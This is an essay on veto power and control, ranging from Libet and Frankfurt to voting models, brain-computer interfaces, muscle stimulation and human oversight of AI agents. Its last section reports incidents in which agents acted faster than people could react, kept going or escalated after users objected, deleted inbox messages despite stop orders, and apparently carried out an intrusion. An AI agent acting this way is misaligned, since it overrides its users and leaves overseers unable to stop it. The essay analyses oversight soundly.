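When a veto holder lets an action go ahead, her contribution is an omission: she fails to stop it. Whiteley (1992) describes an early version of Fischer and Ravizza's theory in which a person could be responsible for an action even if she could not have done otherwise, but could be responsible for an omission only if she could have done what she failed to do. On this view, someone with only a veto is responsible for allowing an action only if she could have stopped it.

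*Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* retells an example from Fischer and Ravizza in which John, walking along a beach, sees a child struggling in the water and decides not to help. Unknown to him, the child would have drowned even if he had jumped in. John may be responsible for deciding not to try, but he does not seem responsible for failing to save the child, because he could not have done so. A person who becomes aware of an urge after the point of no return and decides not to cancel it is in John's position. We might criticise her for being willing to make the movement, but she could not have prevented it.

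Even a working veto does not make an action the veto holder's own. In 1969, Frankfurt imagined a man called Black who wants Jones to perform a certain action and would manipulate Jones's brain if Jones were about to decide against it. Jones performs the action for his own reasons, so Black never has to intervene. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible even though he could not have done otherwise.

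In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci argues that this conclusion conflicts with Frankfurt's own account of guidance. If Black took over Jones's brain, Jones could not prevent or adjust what his body did, so the movement would not be his action. Jones could therefore have avoided performing the action. Di Nucci adds in a note that Black seems to take part even when he does nothing, since he can still intervene in, correct or stop what Jones does.

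This is hard to accept as a general rule. A father on a park bench who is ready to stop his daughter if she starts throwing sand may be responsible for what he lets her do, but he is not building her sandcastle. If readiness to intervene were enough for action, he would be building it too. Di Nucci accepts that a full theory would still have to show that guidance is sufficient for action, and *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, finds the existing versions of the theory problematic.

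### Actions that a veto cannot produce

Libet thought his view suited a morality of restraint, but people also have duties to act. If a man sees a child fall into a pond and no impulse to wade in arises, he has nothing to cancel, and cancelling a decision to stand still would not make his legs move. The same is true of things people merely want to do. Someone who wants to learn the piano can refuse to do other things, but will not learn it unless an impulse to practise eventually arises.

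A defender of the veto can reply that impulses arise all the time, so a person can choose by rejecting them until a suitable one comes. A listener whose radio has only a skip button still has some say in what she hears. If each song has a chance p of being one she likes, the chance that she finds one within n songs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, she has a 65 per cent chance of hearing the song she wants within ten songs and an 88 per cent chance within twenty. Repeated cancelling can thus come close to choosing when suitable options are common and there is plenty of time, but the man at the pond has little time. If the station never plays the song she wants, p is zero and she cannot get it by skipping.

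Refusing an urge may also change which urges arise later. Someone who always ignores the urge to check her phone at dinner may find that it comes less often. But she is then influencing which actions start, and a veto by itself doesn't give her that influence. If her refusals have no such effect, her options and the aims behind them depend entirely on whatever produces her urges.

### Accepting or rejecting a proposal

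Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed this dependence for local referendums. An official such as a school superintendent, whom they call the agenda-setter, proposes a budget, and residents can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fall-back set in advance by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no spending at all. Voters cannot hold out for the budget they want, because nobody but the agenda-setter can propose one.

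With a single voter, we can put the possible outcomes on a line. The status quo is 0, the voter's ideal is 4 and the proposer's ideal is 10. Each of them wants an outcome as close as possible to their own ideal. The voter accepts a proposal x if it is at least as close to her ideal as the status quo is:

|x − 4| ≤ |0 − 4|

This holds for every x from 0 to 8. The proposer knows this, so he proposes 8, the closest to 10 that she will accept. The voter ends up 4 units from her ideal, as far as she was at 0. (Like Romer and Rosenthal, we assume that an indifferent voter says yes. If she said no, he would propose slightly less than 8.) She has an absolute veto and votes in her own interest, but all the benefit goes to the proposer.

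If the proposer's ideal is 5 instead, he proposes 5. The voter accepts, and the outcome is 1 unit from her ideal. Her veto is the same as before, and she gains only because his ideal is closer to hers.

| Status quo | Proposer's ideal | Voter accepts | Outcome | Voter's distance from 4 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 to 8 | 8 | 4, then 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 to 8 | 5 | 4, then 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 to 8 | 0 | 4, then 4 |
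| 2 | 10 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 2, then 2 |
| −4 | 10 | −4 to 12 | 10 | 8, then 6 |

In every row, the voter ends up at least as close to her ideal as she was at the status quo, because she can veto anything worse. Whether she ends up closer depends on the proposer's ideal. When his ideal is −2, they want to move in opposite directions, so nothing changes.

The table also shows why a bad status quo helps the proposer: a power to cancel is most useful when cancelling leaves a tolerable situation. Romer and Rosenthal's example is a highway department that wants to spend as much as possible on a new bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, although the best size for the new bridge should not depend on the state of the old one. Since the department has to demolish the old bridge to build the new one, a right to cancel would be much less useful after the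 demolition, when the alternative is no bridge.

More chances to say no do not necessarily give a voter more control over the result. She can be better off if the proposer may impose some spending without her approval. If he can spend 2 units without a vote, the status quo rises from 0 to 2, and the most he can get approved falls from 8 to 6. She loses her veto over the first 2 units, but the result is 2 units closer to her ideal.

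The voter would do better if she could convince the proposer that she would reject anything above 5, because he would rather have 5 than 0. But if he offers 7 anyway, she is worse off rejecting it than accepting it, so he has little reason to believe her. This might change if they met repeatedly and she could gain a reputation for refusing, but Romer and Rosenthal consider a single vote in which everyone's preferences are known.

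Lupia (1992) drops full information and assumes that voters know the status quo better than the new proposal and are unsure what the agenda-setter wants. On the line, if the voter mistakes a proposal at 9 for one at 7, she accepts it and ends up 5 units from her ideal, worse off than at the status quo. If she can't tell whether a proposal is at 5 or 11, and 11 is slightly more likely, she should reject it, but she then loses a better outcome whenever the proposal is really at 5. Even the protection a veto gives therefore depends on being able to understand what is going on, as Frankfurt's driver can.

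### An impulse compared with a machine's proposal

Libet's brain differs from the agenda-setter in one important way, because it does not work out how much the person will put up with. Suppose that proposals come at random, evenly spread between 0 and 10, and the voter gets one of them. She accepts anything up to 8, which happens 80 per cent of the time and leaves her 2 units from her ideal on average. Otherwise she stays at 0, 4 units away. Her average distance is

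0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4

This is better than the 4 units she gets from a proposer who wants 10 and knows her limit. A veto holder is at greater risk from a capable proposer with different aims than from an aimless one.

A person's impulses are not random either, and are usually connected in some way with her aims. In *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, Liljenström (2021) writes that intentions are often unconscious, arise from emotion, physiology and thought, and often compete with one another. A person then decides to act on one of them. For example, someone may have long intended to go to Paris, but decides to go when an opportunity comes and buys a train ticket. Liljenström thinks this order may reverse in laboratory tasks with finger movements, so that the intention follows from a decision. On the earlier-intention argument, the urge that Libet's students could cancel also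 resulted partly from their own decision to take part.

A machine's proposal may have no such connection with the person who can cancel it. It may reflect aims that a manufacturer or employer chose, and a history that she does not share. This seems a good reason not to extend Libet's account of control to machines.

The difference cannot simply be that impulses arise inside the person's head, though. Libet mentions alien hand syndrome, in which a patient with a frontal lobe injury may find one hand unbuttoning her shirt while she is trying to button it. The movement comes from her own brain and even looks purposeful, but if she managed to hold the hand back, she would have vetoed an action that was no more hers than a machine's. Libet also describes patients who, when electrical stimulation of the motor cortex made their muscles contract, said that the stimulator had imposed the movement.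 Frankfurt's driver guides a car that gravity moves, though gravity is neither in his head nor part of his history.

Fischer's requirement that the mechanism be the person's own comes closer to the difference. In his view, a person under secret mind control may respond to reasons, but the mechanism is not hers. She makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (Ovenden 2018) rejects the overall account of guidance control, but explains taking responsibility as seeing oneself as the agent of the behaviour the mechanism produces. People usually take this view of their ordinary impulses, but the patient does not take it of her alien hand, and few people would take it of a stranger's machine.

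A machine may be in the same position as an ordinary impulse if the person set it up to serve her own plan. Suppose a woman installs a sprinkler to water her vegetables at dawn. She chooses the beds, days and amount, and can cancel each watering from her phone. Next door, a landlord has installed the same sprinkler for his lawn and given his tenant the same cancel button. Neither the woman nor the tenant starts the water in the morning. But the woman's sprinkler carries out a decision she made, as the wrist movements of Libet's students carried out a decision of theirs, while the tenant can only stop the landlord's plan.

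The reply therefore has some force. On the line, the woman has set the proposer's ideal at or near her own. She may have a better claim to the watering than a man trying to quit smoking has to his craving for a cigarette, even though the craving arises in his brain and has a long history there.

But a machine set up to serve a plan may not keep serving it. If the woman digs up her vegetables, the sprinkler will go on watering bare earth until she resets it. Her own impulse to fetch the watering can would probably fade, though habits can also outlast their purpose, as when someone who has just moved drives towards her old house. She may also have failed to foresee something, such as overnight rain. She would notice it if she were watering by hand, but a sprinkler without a rain sensor would run anyway.

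Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply a similar standard to cars that can switch between a human driver and an automatic system. Their "tracking condition" connects human control with whether the system responds to human reasons. By that standard, a good sprinkler would stop for rain even if the woman were still asleep. It would be more like an ordinary impulse, which changes with what the person sees and wants, and she would need her cancel button less often.

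Accepting the reply also means giving the veto a smaller role. Suppose both cancel buttons break. The woman can no longer stop the water on a wet morning, but her vegetables still get the water she planned for them, so she keeps much of her control, like Fischer in the car with the faulty steering. The tenant has no control left. If a machine that carries out a person's plan gives her control comparable to what she has over her own movements, most of that control comes from having made the plan, and the button adds a safeguard.

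## When a machine starts the movement: brain-computer interfaces, muscle stimulation and autopilots

A sprinkler carries out a plan that its owner made days earlier. Other devices act within a fraction of a second of a person's decision, and sometimes before it. A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain recordings into commands for a machine, such as a cursor, a wheelchair or an artificial arm. Researchers have developed BCIs mainly for people with paralysis, but a computer that detects that a person is preparing to move could also make healthy people faster, because it can act before their muscles do.

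### Acting on early brain signals

Blankertz and colleagues describe an attempt by Haufe and colleagues to speed up emergency braking in this way. Eighteen people drove in a simulator at 100 km/h, 20 metres behind another car. Now and then the car in front braked hard, and participants had to brake immediately to avoid a crash. A computer learned to tell these moments from normal driving, using the pedals, the EEG and muscle activity in the leg. The useful brain signals included the visual response to the brake lights and a readiness potential (RP) before the driver pressed the pedal. From about 200 ms after the brake lights came on, the EEG and muscle recordings gave the computer information it could not yet get from the pedals.

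Haufe and colleagues estimated that an automatic system could save about 130 ms, which would shorten the braking distance at 100 km/h by a little over 3.6 metres. They later tested 20 people in a real car on a test track and confirmed that the detection works there too.

This gain comes out of the time in which the driver could change her mind. If a device brings the effect of an action forward by g milliseconds, the last chance to prevent that effect also comes g milliseconds earlier. Someone who had w milliseconds for a veto now has

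w − g

Subtracting a gain of 130 ms from Libet's window of 100 ms leaves −30 ms, so the device acts before she can cancel. With the 300 to 700 ms estimated for typing, she would still have 170 to 570 ms. Braking for an obstacle differs from both tasks, so these figures only illustrate how a faster trigger shortens the time she has to cancel.

The driver also loses her usual way of cancelling, which is to keep her foot where it is. Once the computer has applied the brakes, she needs a separate command to release them.

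Blankertz and colleagues therefore warn against triggering critical actions from such signals. In their group's duel, people could still cancel a movement after the RP had begun, so a driver may still realise that swerving would be better. The computer cannot simply wait until her decision is final, because the EEG may not show when that is.

The warning applies most clearly to actions that are hard to undo and can wait a tenth of a second. In an emergency, braking too late can also kill someone, so braking 130 ms sooner may be worth an occasional mistake. Blankertz and colleagues mention that the early signal could instead be used to tighten the seat belts, which does little harm if the driver then decides not to brake.

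An interface may also act when the user has no intention to move. Brain activity never stops, and *Classifying motion states from neural activity of non-human primates for brain-computer interfaces* (2026) describes how decoders connected to implanted electrodes turn idle activity into unintended motion, such as erratic cursor movements. If the accumulator model is right, an early trigger makes this problem worse, because some fluctuations that would have faded without leading to an action would now cause one, which the user would have to veto.

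### A veto for artificial limbs

Mirabella (2012), in *Volitional Inhibition and Brain–Machine Interfaces*, complained that designers had almost completely neglected people's ability to suppress a movement. An interface that decodes only commands to move can't respond when a user changes her mind. He wanted interfaces to also decode the brain activity that suppresses a prepared action.

Mirabella pointed to two first steps, both based on recordings from monkeys. Ifft and colleagues extracted signals from single neurons that could reproduce the suppression and replacement of a movement plan. Yang and colleagues built an electronic circuit that imitated performance in a task that requires stopping an eye movement. Mirabella acknowledged that the first result came from heavily trained animals and might not carry over easily to humans. The second might not apply to arm movements, because the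 brain seems to control them differently from eye movements.

Clausen, Fetz and colleagues (2017) proposed that every semi-autonomous system should include some form of veto. In such a system, the user might select a cup with a brain signal while the robot arm computes how to reach it. The veto can come from a source other than the brain, as in their example of an existing system that the user can override by moving her eyes. A separate channel has an advantage, because a decoder that has just misread the command to move may also misread the command to stop.

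Being able to veto a movement also affects who is responsible for an accident. According to Clausen and colleagues, a user could be liable for failing to veto, just as a driver may be liable for failing to brake. She could also be negligent for using an unpredictable robot in a risky situation, such as picking up a baby. Clausen and colleagues compare her to a driver who knowingly fails to take his medication properly and causes injuries during an epileptic seizure. Libet used seizures as an example of behaviour for which nobody is responsible. They agree that the driver has no control during the seizure, but Clausen and colleagues hold him responsible for an earlier choice he did control.

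Clausen and colleagues' argument about liability assumes that the veto works. If the user moves her eyes and the arm keeps going, she could not have stopped it, just as the man on the beach could not have saved the child. They accept that the safe and legal uses of a system depend on how reliable the veto signal is. They suggest a recorder that would help courts distinguish a malfunction from misuse, though it would also intrude on the user's privacy. An eye signal is useless to people with complete locked-in syndrome, who cannot move their eyes and have the fewest other ways to object.

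### How quickly and reliably a command gets through

Surjo Soekadar, who co-wrote the proposal, had already helped to build such a system. *Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)* (Witkowski, Cortese and colleagues, 2014) combined EEG with EOG, which records eye movements through electrodes on the skin, to make a motorised hand exoskeleton safer. *Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction* (Nann, Peekhaus and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to two hands. Eight healthy people and four people with tetraplegia used brain signals to close exoskeletons shown on a screen, and eye signals to open them.

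*Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control* (2018) gives error rates and times for a device that helps people reach for a cup and drink from it.

| | Brain signal (EEG) | Eye signal (EOG) |
|---|---|---|
| Commands recognised | 64.7% | 94.3% |
| False alarms | 17.0% | 5.7% |
| Average time to start | 2.75 s | 1.49 s |

We can combine the first two rows into a rough measure of actual control:

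C = P(the device acts | the person wants it to) − P(the device acts | she does not)

C is 1 if the device always does what she wants and 0 if her wishes make no difference. It is about 0.48 (0.647 − 0.170) for the brain signal and about 0.89 (0.943 − 0.057) for the eye signal.

These figures cover commands in general. If stop commands given by eye work equally well, about one in 18 fails, and when one succeeds, the arm still moves for another second and a half. People need only about a fifth of a second to stop their own hand. At 20 centimetres per second, the arm would travel 30 centimetres before it stopped. This may be acceptable when the user is reaching for an empty cup, but not for a pan of boiling water.

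Designers can trade missed intentions for false alarms, or the reverse, by changing how strong a signal must be before the device responds. *Comparison of Classifier Calibration Schemes for Movement Intention Detection* (2025) suggests that in rehabilitation it may be better to detect more real intentions and accept more false alarms, though too many could weaken the user's sense of agency. For a veto, the start and stop commands could have different thresholds, so that the arm needs a clear signal to start but only a weak one to stop. This is safe only if stopping is safe, and a hand that stops by letting go of a full cup will spill it.

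The same work warns that detection rates from recordings probably overstate performance in live use. Researchers who analyse a recording already know when the movement occurred and can select the right stretch of signal. A live system has to monitor the signal continuously, which gives it many more chances to make errors.

### Measuring the feeling of control

A person's feeling of control may differ a great deal from C. Researchers can ask participants about this feeling, but they may give the answer they think the experimenter wants, as *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* (2019) points out. Many experiments therefore also measure intentional binding, an apparent shortening of the time between an act and its effect. In the original version, which used Libet's clock, people pressed a button and then heard a sound. According to *Prosthetic embodiment*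 (2022), the interval seemed shorter when they pressed voluntarily than when the movement was involuntary. Later experiments often omit the clock and ask people to estimate the interval in milliseconds.

Researchers disagree about whether binding measures agency. Some think it comes from believing that one event caused the other, which could happen without any intentional act. The classic comparison also varies predictability as well as intention, because a person knows when she is about to press a button but not when an outside force will move her finger. A better test would compare her own press with a machine's press that is equally predictable and causes the same sound. If the interval seemed to shrink equally in both cases, binding would not be specific to her own agency.

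*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both binding and direct ratings to study autopilots. Thirteen people without flying expertise supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on its path, the participant or the autopilot had to choose a new heading, enter it and engage it. Participants worked at four levels of automation, in random order.

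| Level | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic choice | System | Participant | Participant |
| Approval only | System | System | Participant |
| Full automation | System | System | System |

Participants learned whether the manoeuvre had worked from a message 750, 1500 or 2250 ms after engagement. They estimated this delay in each of the nine trials per level. At the end of each level, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With every step towards full automation, the estimated delays became longer and the ratings fell.

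Within each person, the two measures correlated strongly (−0.84 on average), which Berberian and colleagues count as support for using binding to measure agency. But each correlation uses only four points, and any two measures that change steadily over four steps will correlate strongly, whatever causes the changes. Automation also didn't significantly change the estimates at the shortest delay.

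Attention might explain part of the result, because people often underestimate time when they are busy, and someone who has just chosen and entered a heading is busier than someone who has only watched. Under full automation, participants also had no key press to count from, so they counted from a light and a sound instead.

The approval level is the closest of the four to a power to cancel. No manoeuvre began until the participant pressed the button, so she could have prevented all of them by doing nothing. Yet participants felt less responsible for the manoeuvre than when they had chosen the heading themselves. They may have been right, because they were asked about causing the manoeuvre, and they had decided whether it happened without choosing which manoeuvre it would be.

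However, requiring approval differs from allowing a veto, because an action that needs approval does not happen if the person does nothing. Berberian and colleagues did not include a level at which the manoeuvre went ahead unless the participant stopped it. They also did not test whether participants would have refused a bad heading, so the ratings measure how much control participants felt they had at each level, but not how well they used it.

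The sense of agency may still affect actual control, because a working stop is of little use to an operator who no longer pays attention. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) describes the proposal that operators who lose their sense of agency cope badly when automated equipment fails. It cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447 as cases in which operators may have been unable to take back control.

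### Muscle stimulation that comes before the person's own movement

In electrical muscle stimulation, electrodes on the skin deliver a current that makes a muscle contract without a command from the brain. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) asked how much earlier than usual the current can move someone's finger while the movement still feels like her own.

In the first experiment, 12 people had to tap a target on a touchscreen with the ring finger as soon as it appeared. Without help they took 267 ms on average. Each person did 50 trials in which the stimulator moved the finger at a random time between 200 ms before the target appeared and 400 ms after it. They then rated the tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). The average rating was 1.25 when the stimulation came within 10 ms of the target's appearance and 6.81 when it came about 300 ms later, but at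 that later time the device no longer made people faster.

Between these extremes, ratings fell gradually as the device gained more time. With F as felt agency on a scale from 0 to 1, and g as the gain in milliseconds over the person's usual reaction time, the fitted curve is

F = 1/(1 + e^(0.017(g − 77.6)))

This gives 0.79 for no gain, 0.49 for a gain of 80 ms and 0.20 for a gain of 160 ms. Kasahara and colleagues chose 80 ms as the best compromise. With a usual reaction time of 280 ms and a delay of 40 ms between triggering the stimulation and the tap, the device must fire 280 − 80 − 40 = 160 ms after the target appears. With the 80 ms gain, felt agency is only about half its possible maximum. The curve accounts for just over half of the variation in the ratings.

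Twelve new participants then tried this timing. They gave higher ratings to taps triggered at 160 ms than to taps triggered as soon as the target appeared, but the highest ratings went to taps they made themselves while feeling a harmless tingle. When they relaxed and let the device move their finger, the average rating was 1.1. Their taps were no slower when they relaxed than when they also tried to tap. The stimulation therefore seems to have determined when the finger moved in both cases, and participants took some credit for the tap only when they had wanted to move.

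Some participants were entirely unaware that the device had contributed. One from the first experiment said that when he gave a rating of 7, he had not noticed that the stimulation had moved him.

Kasahara and colleagues deliberately gave participants no choice, since everyone always wanted to tap. We can't calculate C from their experiments because there were no trials in which the person wanted to keep still.

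Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Myo Action*, added such trials. Twelve people had to tap a sensor when a green light came on and keep still when it was red, with equal numbers of each. In one condition, the stimulator fired at a preset time, on average 179 ms after the light, whatever its colour. Participants responded correctly on 50.4 per cent of trials, about the score of someone whose finger taps every time. With equal numbers of green and red trials, C is twice the accuracy minus 1, so here it is

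2 × 0.504 − 1 = 0.008

The participants' wishes made almost no difference to whether the finger tapped. They had too little time to stop, and the current would have contracted the muscle anyway. In *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping* (2025), people took 264 ms after a signal to stop even their own hand movements, which is 85 ms longer than the stimulator's delay.

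The ratings followed a different pattern. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their feeling of control 3.5 on average when the light was green and 1.5 when it was red. They could not prevent the tap in either case, but it felt more like their own when they wanted it. Such a rating partly measures whether the outcome matches the person's intention, and a machine can produce that match without giving them any control.

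Tanaka and colleagues designed a second device that fires only when electrodes detect activity in the muscle that moves the finger. It still saves time because an electrical current contracts a muscle faster than a voluntary command does. Accuracy rose to 89.2 per cent, which makes C about 0.78. Ratings rose to 5.3 for green and 6.1 for red. When the light was green, participants took 242 ms, compared with 232 ms for the preset stimulator and 258 ms in practice trials without help. The second device thus restored most of their control, though responses were 10 ms slower than with the preset stimulator.

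A veto can still fail when the device waits for muscle activity, because people sometimes stop a movement after a small burst of that activity. The device might turn such a burst into a complete tap. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to false activations, some of which may have arisen this way.

Another approach leaves the movement to the person. Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025), in *Primed Action*, used magnetic pulses to prepare the motor cortex without causing a movement. Users kept more of their sense of agency than with muscle stimulation, but they reacted only 8 ms faster. Because the pulse does not move the hand by itself, users can presumably still hold back. However, *Myo Action* notes that nobody has yet confirmed the benefit in tasks that involve a decision.

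### Agency with an implanted interface

An implanted interface can separate intention, movement and feedback in a way that is impossible with a healthy hand. In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings from a man with tetraplegia who had 96 electrodes in his left motor cortex. A computer recognised which of four hand movements he was attempting, and a sleeve of electrodes on his arm then stimulated the muscles to carry it out.

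In the first experiment, the sleeve sometimes produced the opposite of the movement he intended, for instance opening his hand when he was trying to close it. He could not see his own hand, but a virtual hand on a screen showed either the intended movement or the opposite one. After each trial he said whether he had generated the movement. He consistently answered yes when both the real and virtual hands did what he intended, and no when both did the opposite.

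When only one of them obeyed, his answers varied. They depended partly on where a brain rhythm of about 8 cycles per second was in its cycle about a quarter of a second before the movement. The RP tended to be larger before he said yes, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Some of his "yes" answers, meaning that he felt he had generated the movement, came when the virtual hand did what he was trying to do and his real hand did the opposite. His "no" answers could also be misleading, because the sleeve acted only after the computer had detected an attempt. Since the kind of conflict explained little of the variation in his answers, they are a poor guide to what he controlled.

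In the second experiment, the man used a clock to report when his hand had moved, either after the computer had detected his intention or after the sleeve had moved it at random. He reported both kinds of movement too early, by a median of 498 ms when intended and 384 ms when random. Bertoni and colleagues interpret this shift of about 114 ms towards the intention as an implicit sign of agency. This measure has the same weakness as other clock reports, and both experiments involved only one, highly practised user. A further experiment with healthy people and an EEG-based interface also linked agency ratings to brain rhythms before the movement, which makes it less likely that the finding is unique to him.

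Other experiments removed the user's control. *Mine Works Better* (2021) describes studies in which people tried to operate an interface by imagining movements, while the system ignored their brain signals and reported success on 80 per cent of attempts. They still felt a sense of agency, even with delays of up to three seconds. Overly positive feedback also helped people who had been bad at activating the interface, but it made those who had been good at it worse.

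## Cancelling the actions of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account. A person gives it a goal, and the agent chooses a step, carries it out, reads the result and chooses the next. The steps usually change files or send messages, but an agent can also operate equipment such as a laboratory robot. The person can follow the steps on a screen and press a key to interrupt.

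Many agents also have a more cautious setting, in which they wait for the person's permission before certain steps. If she can only interrupt the agent, it carries on unless she acts, just as a movement in Libet's account goes ahead unless it is consciously vetoed.

Unlike conscious will in that account, the person sets the goal. But a goal such as "repair the login page" leaves hundreds of steps open, and the agent chooses them. Often she can only veto each step.

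### The time needed to stop a step

A veto over a step works only if

N + J + S < U

where N is the time the person needs to notice the step, J the time she needs to judge it, S the time before her stop takes effect, and U the time until nobody can undo the step. U plays the part that the point of no return plays for a hand movement.

Suppose a reviewer needs 10 seconds for each step: 3 to notice it, 6 to judge it and 1 for the stop to take effect. If the agent takes an irreversible step every 2 seconds, she cannot prevent a bad one. By the time her stop takes effect, the agent has finished that step and four more, so she can only prevent the steps after those.

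A delay gives her more time. If each step takes effect 12 seconds after the agent proposes it, she can stop any step that she starts checking right away. But the agent proposes five steps in the time she needs to check one. If she checks them in order, she finishes the second step 6 seconds after it has taken effect. To keep up, she has to skip four steps out of five.

An undo option helps more in this example. If she can reverse any step within an hour of the agent taking it, she can check every step of a run that lasts up to 15 minutes, although she reaches the last of its 450 steps almost an hour after the agent takes it. She can also look at the finished work first, which may be quicker than checking each step.

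| Arrangement | Time until a step is final | Steps she can check in time |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 2 seconds | None |
| Delay before each step takes effect | 12 seconds | One in five |
| Undo option | 1 hour | All, in runs of up to 15 minutes |
| Agent waits for approval | No limit | All, but each step takes 12 seconds instead of 2 |

Some actions cannot be undone. A backup can restore a deleted file, but nobody can take back a password that an agent has published. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers almost a million actions by agents using the company's models, and only 0.8 per cent of them appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes one action every 2 seconds would take an irreversible one about every four minutes. A reviewer who needs 10 seconds per action could easily check all the irreversible ones if the agent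 waited only at those.

This solution requires something to identify the irreversible steps correctly. Anthropic used its own model to classify actions, and the company could not trace how single actions combined over a longer run. If an agent copies a customer list into a shared folder, that step can be undone until someone else opens the folder.

The inequality can fail in other ways. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of incidents, includes agents that completed consequential actions faster than anyone could reasonably react, and agents that continued or even escalated after the user objected. In the second group, the user noticed the problem and judged it correctly, but S had no upper limit.

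*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A written order to stop is just more text for the agent to interpret. Cutting off its access to the inbox would be a more dependable way to stop it.

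Noticing can also take much longer than a few seconds. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the intrusion of 11 to 13 July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so a power to stop them was of no use until then.

### Patriot operators in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system gave people a similar veto long before AI agents existed. In automatic mode, it identifies a target and launches missiles unless an operator cancels. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, wrote in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

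Lack of time was only part of the problem. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado (2004) found that the system had mistaken the aircraft for a missile heading towards the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. They had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system, and they lacked communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace. More time might not have changed their decision if the screen had still shown a missile, although the inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

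The F/A-18 case came closer to a missed veto. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers made ready in response to an apparent incoming missile. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The target was false, and the missiles hit the F/A-18 instead.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2005 that operators have more involvement and control. It noted that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights in an area with some 60 Patriot units. With so many flights, even a very rare failure could kill someone. Rare failures also matter for an agent that takes thousands of steps a day, because it has so many chances to make a mistake.

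### How many bad actions get through

Having enough time does not help if the person does not look, or looks and sees nothing wrong. If she reviews a share r of the agent's actions and recognises a bad one with probability d, the share of bad actions that goes through is

1 − r·d

A reviewer who can check one step in five has r = 0.2. If she recognises 80 per cent of the bad steps she checks, the share of bad steps that get through is 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84. Out of 100 bad steps, she checks 20, stops 16 and lets 84 through.

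The formula assumes she is as likely to review a bad action as a good one. If she can tell from a title or a file name which steps deserve attention, she may review most of the bad ones while looking at few steps overall. Many people try to do this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 76.6 per cent of software practitioners checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others.

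Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides a measured value for d. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and once per session replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Every tester had to answer the prompt, so r was 1, but 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands still went through, slightly more than with the imaginary reviewer who skips four steps out of five.

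The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, so d may fall as r rises. Suppose d falls to 0.05 for a person who answers every prompt but stays at 0.17 for one who sees only 40 per cent of them. The first person stops 5 per cent of bad actions and the second stops 0.4 × 0.17, or 6.8 per cent. Asking less often could then give slightly more protection.

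Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this result, because it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. A developer whose own files are at risk might look more closely, but might also be more hurried.

### What users of coding agents do

In Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of people using Claude Code for their own work, new users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with around 750 sessions behind them. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1 per cent grew from under 25 minutes to over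 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so they may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

According to the company's later figures, from August 2026, users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 requests in 100 were harmless. However, the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, perhaps because they find a plan easier to judge than a command. Rejecting a plan also gives them a chance to change what the agent will do, which voters lack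 when only an agenda-setter can make proposals.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share ranged from 36 per cent for internet access to 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

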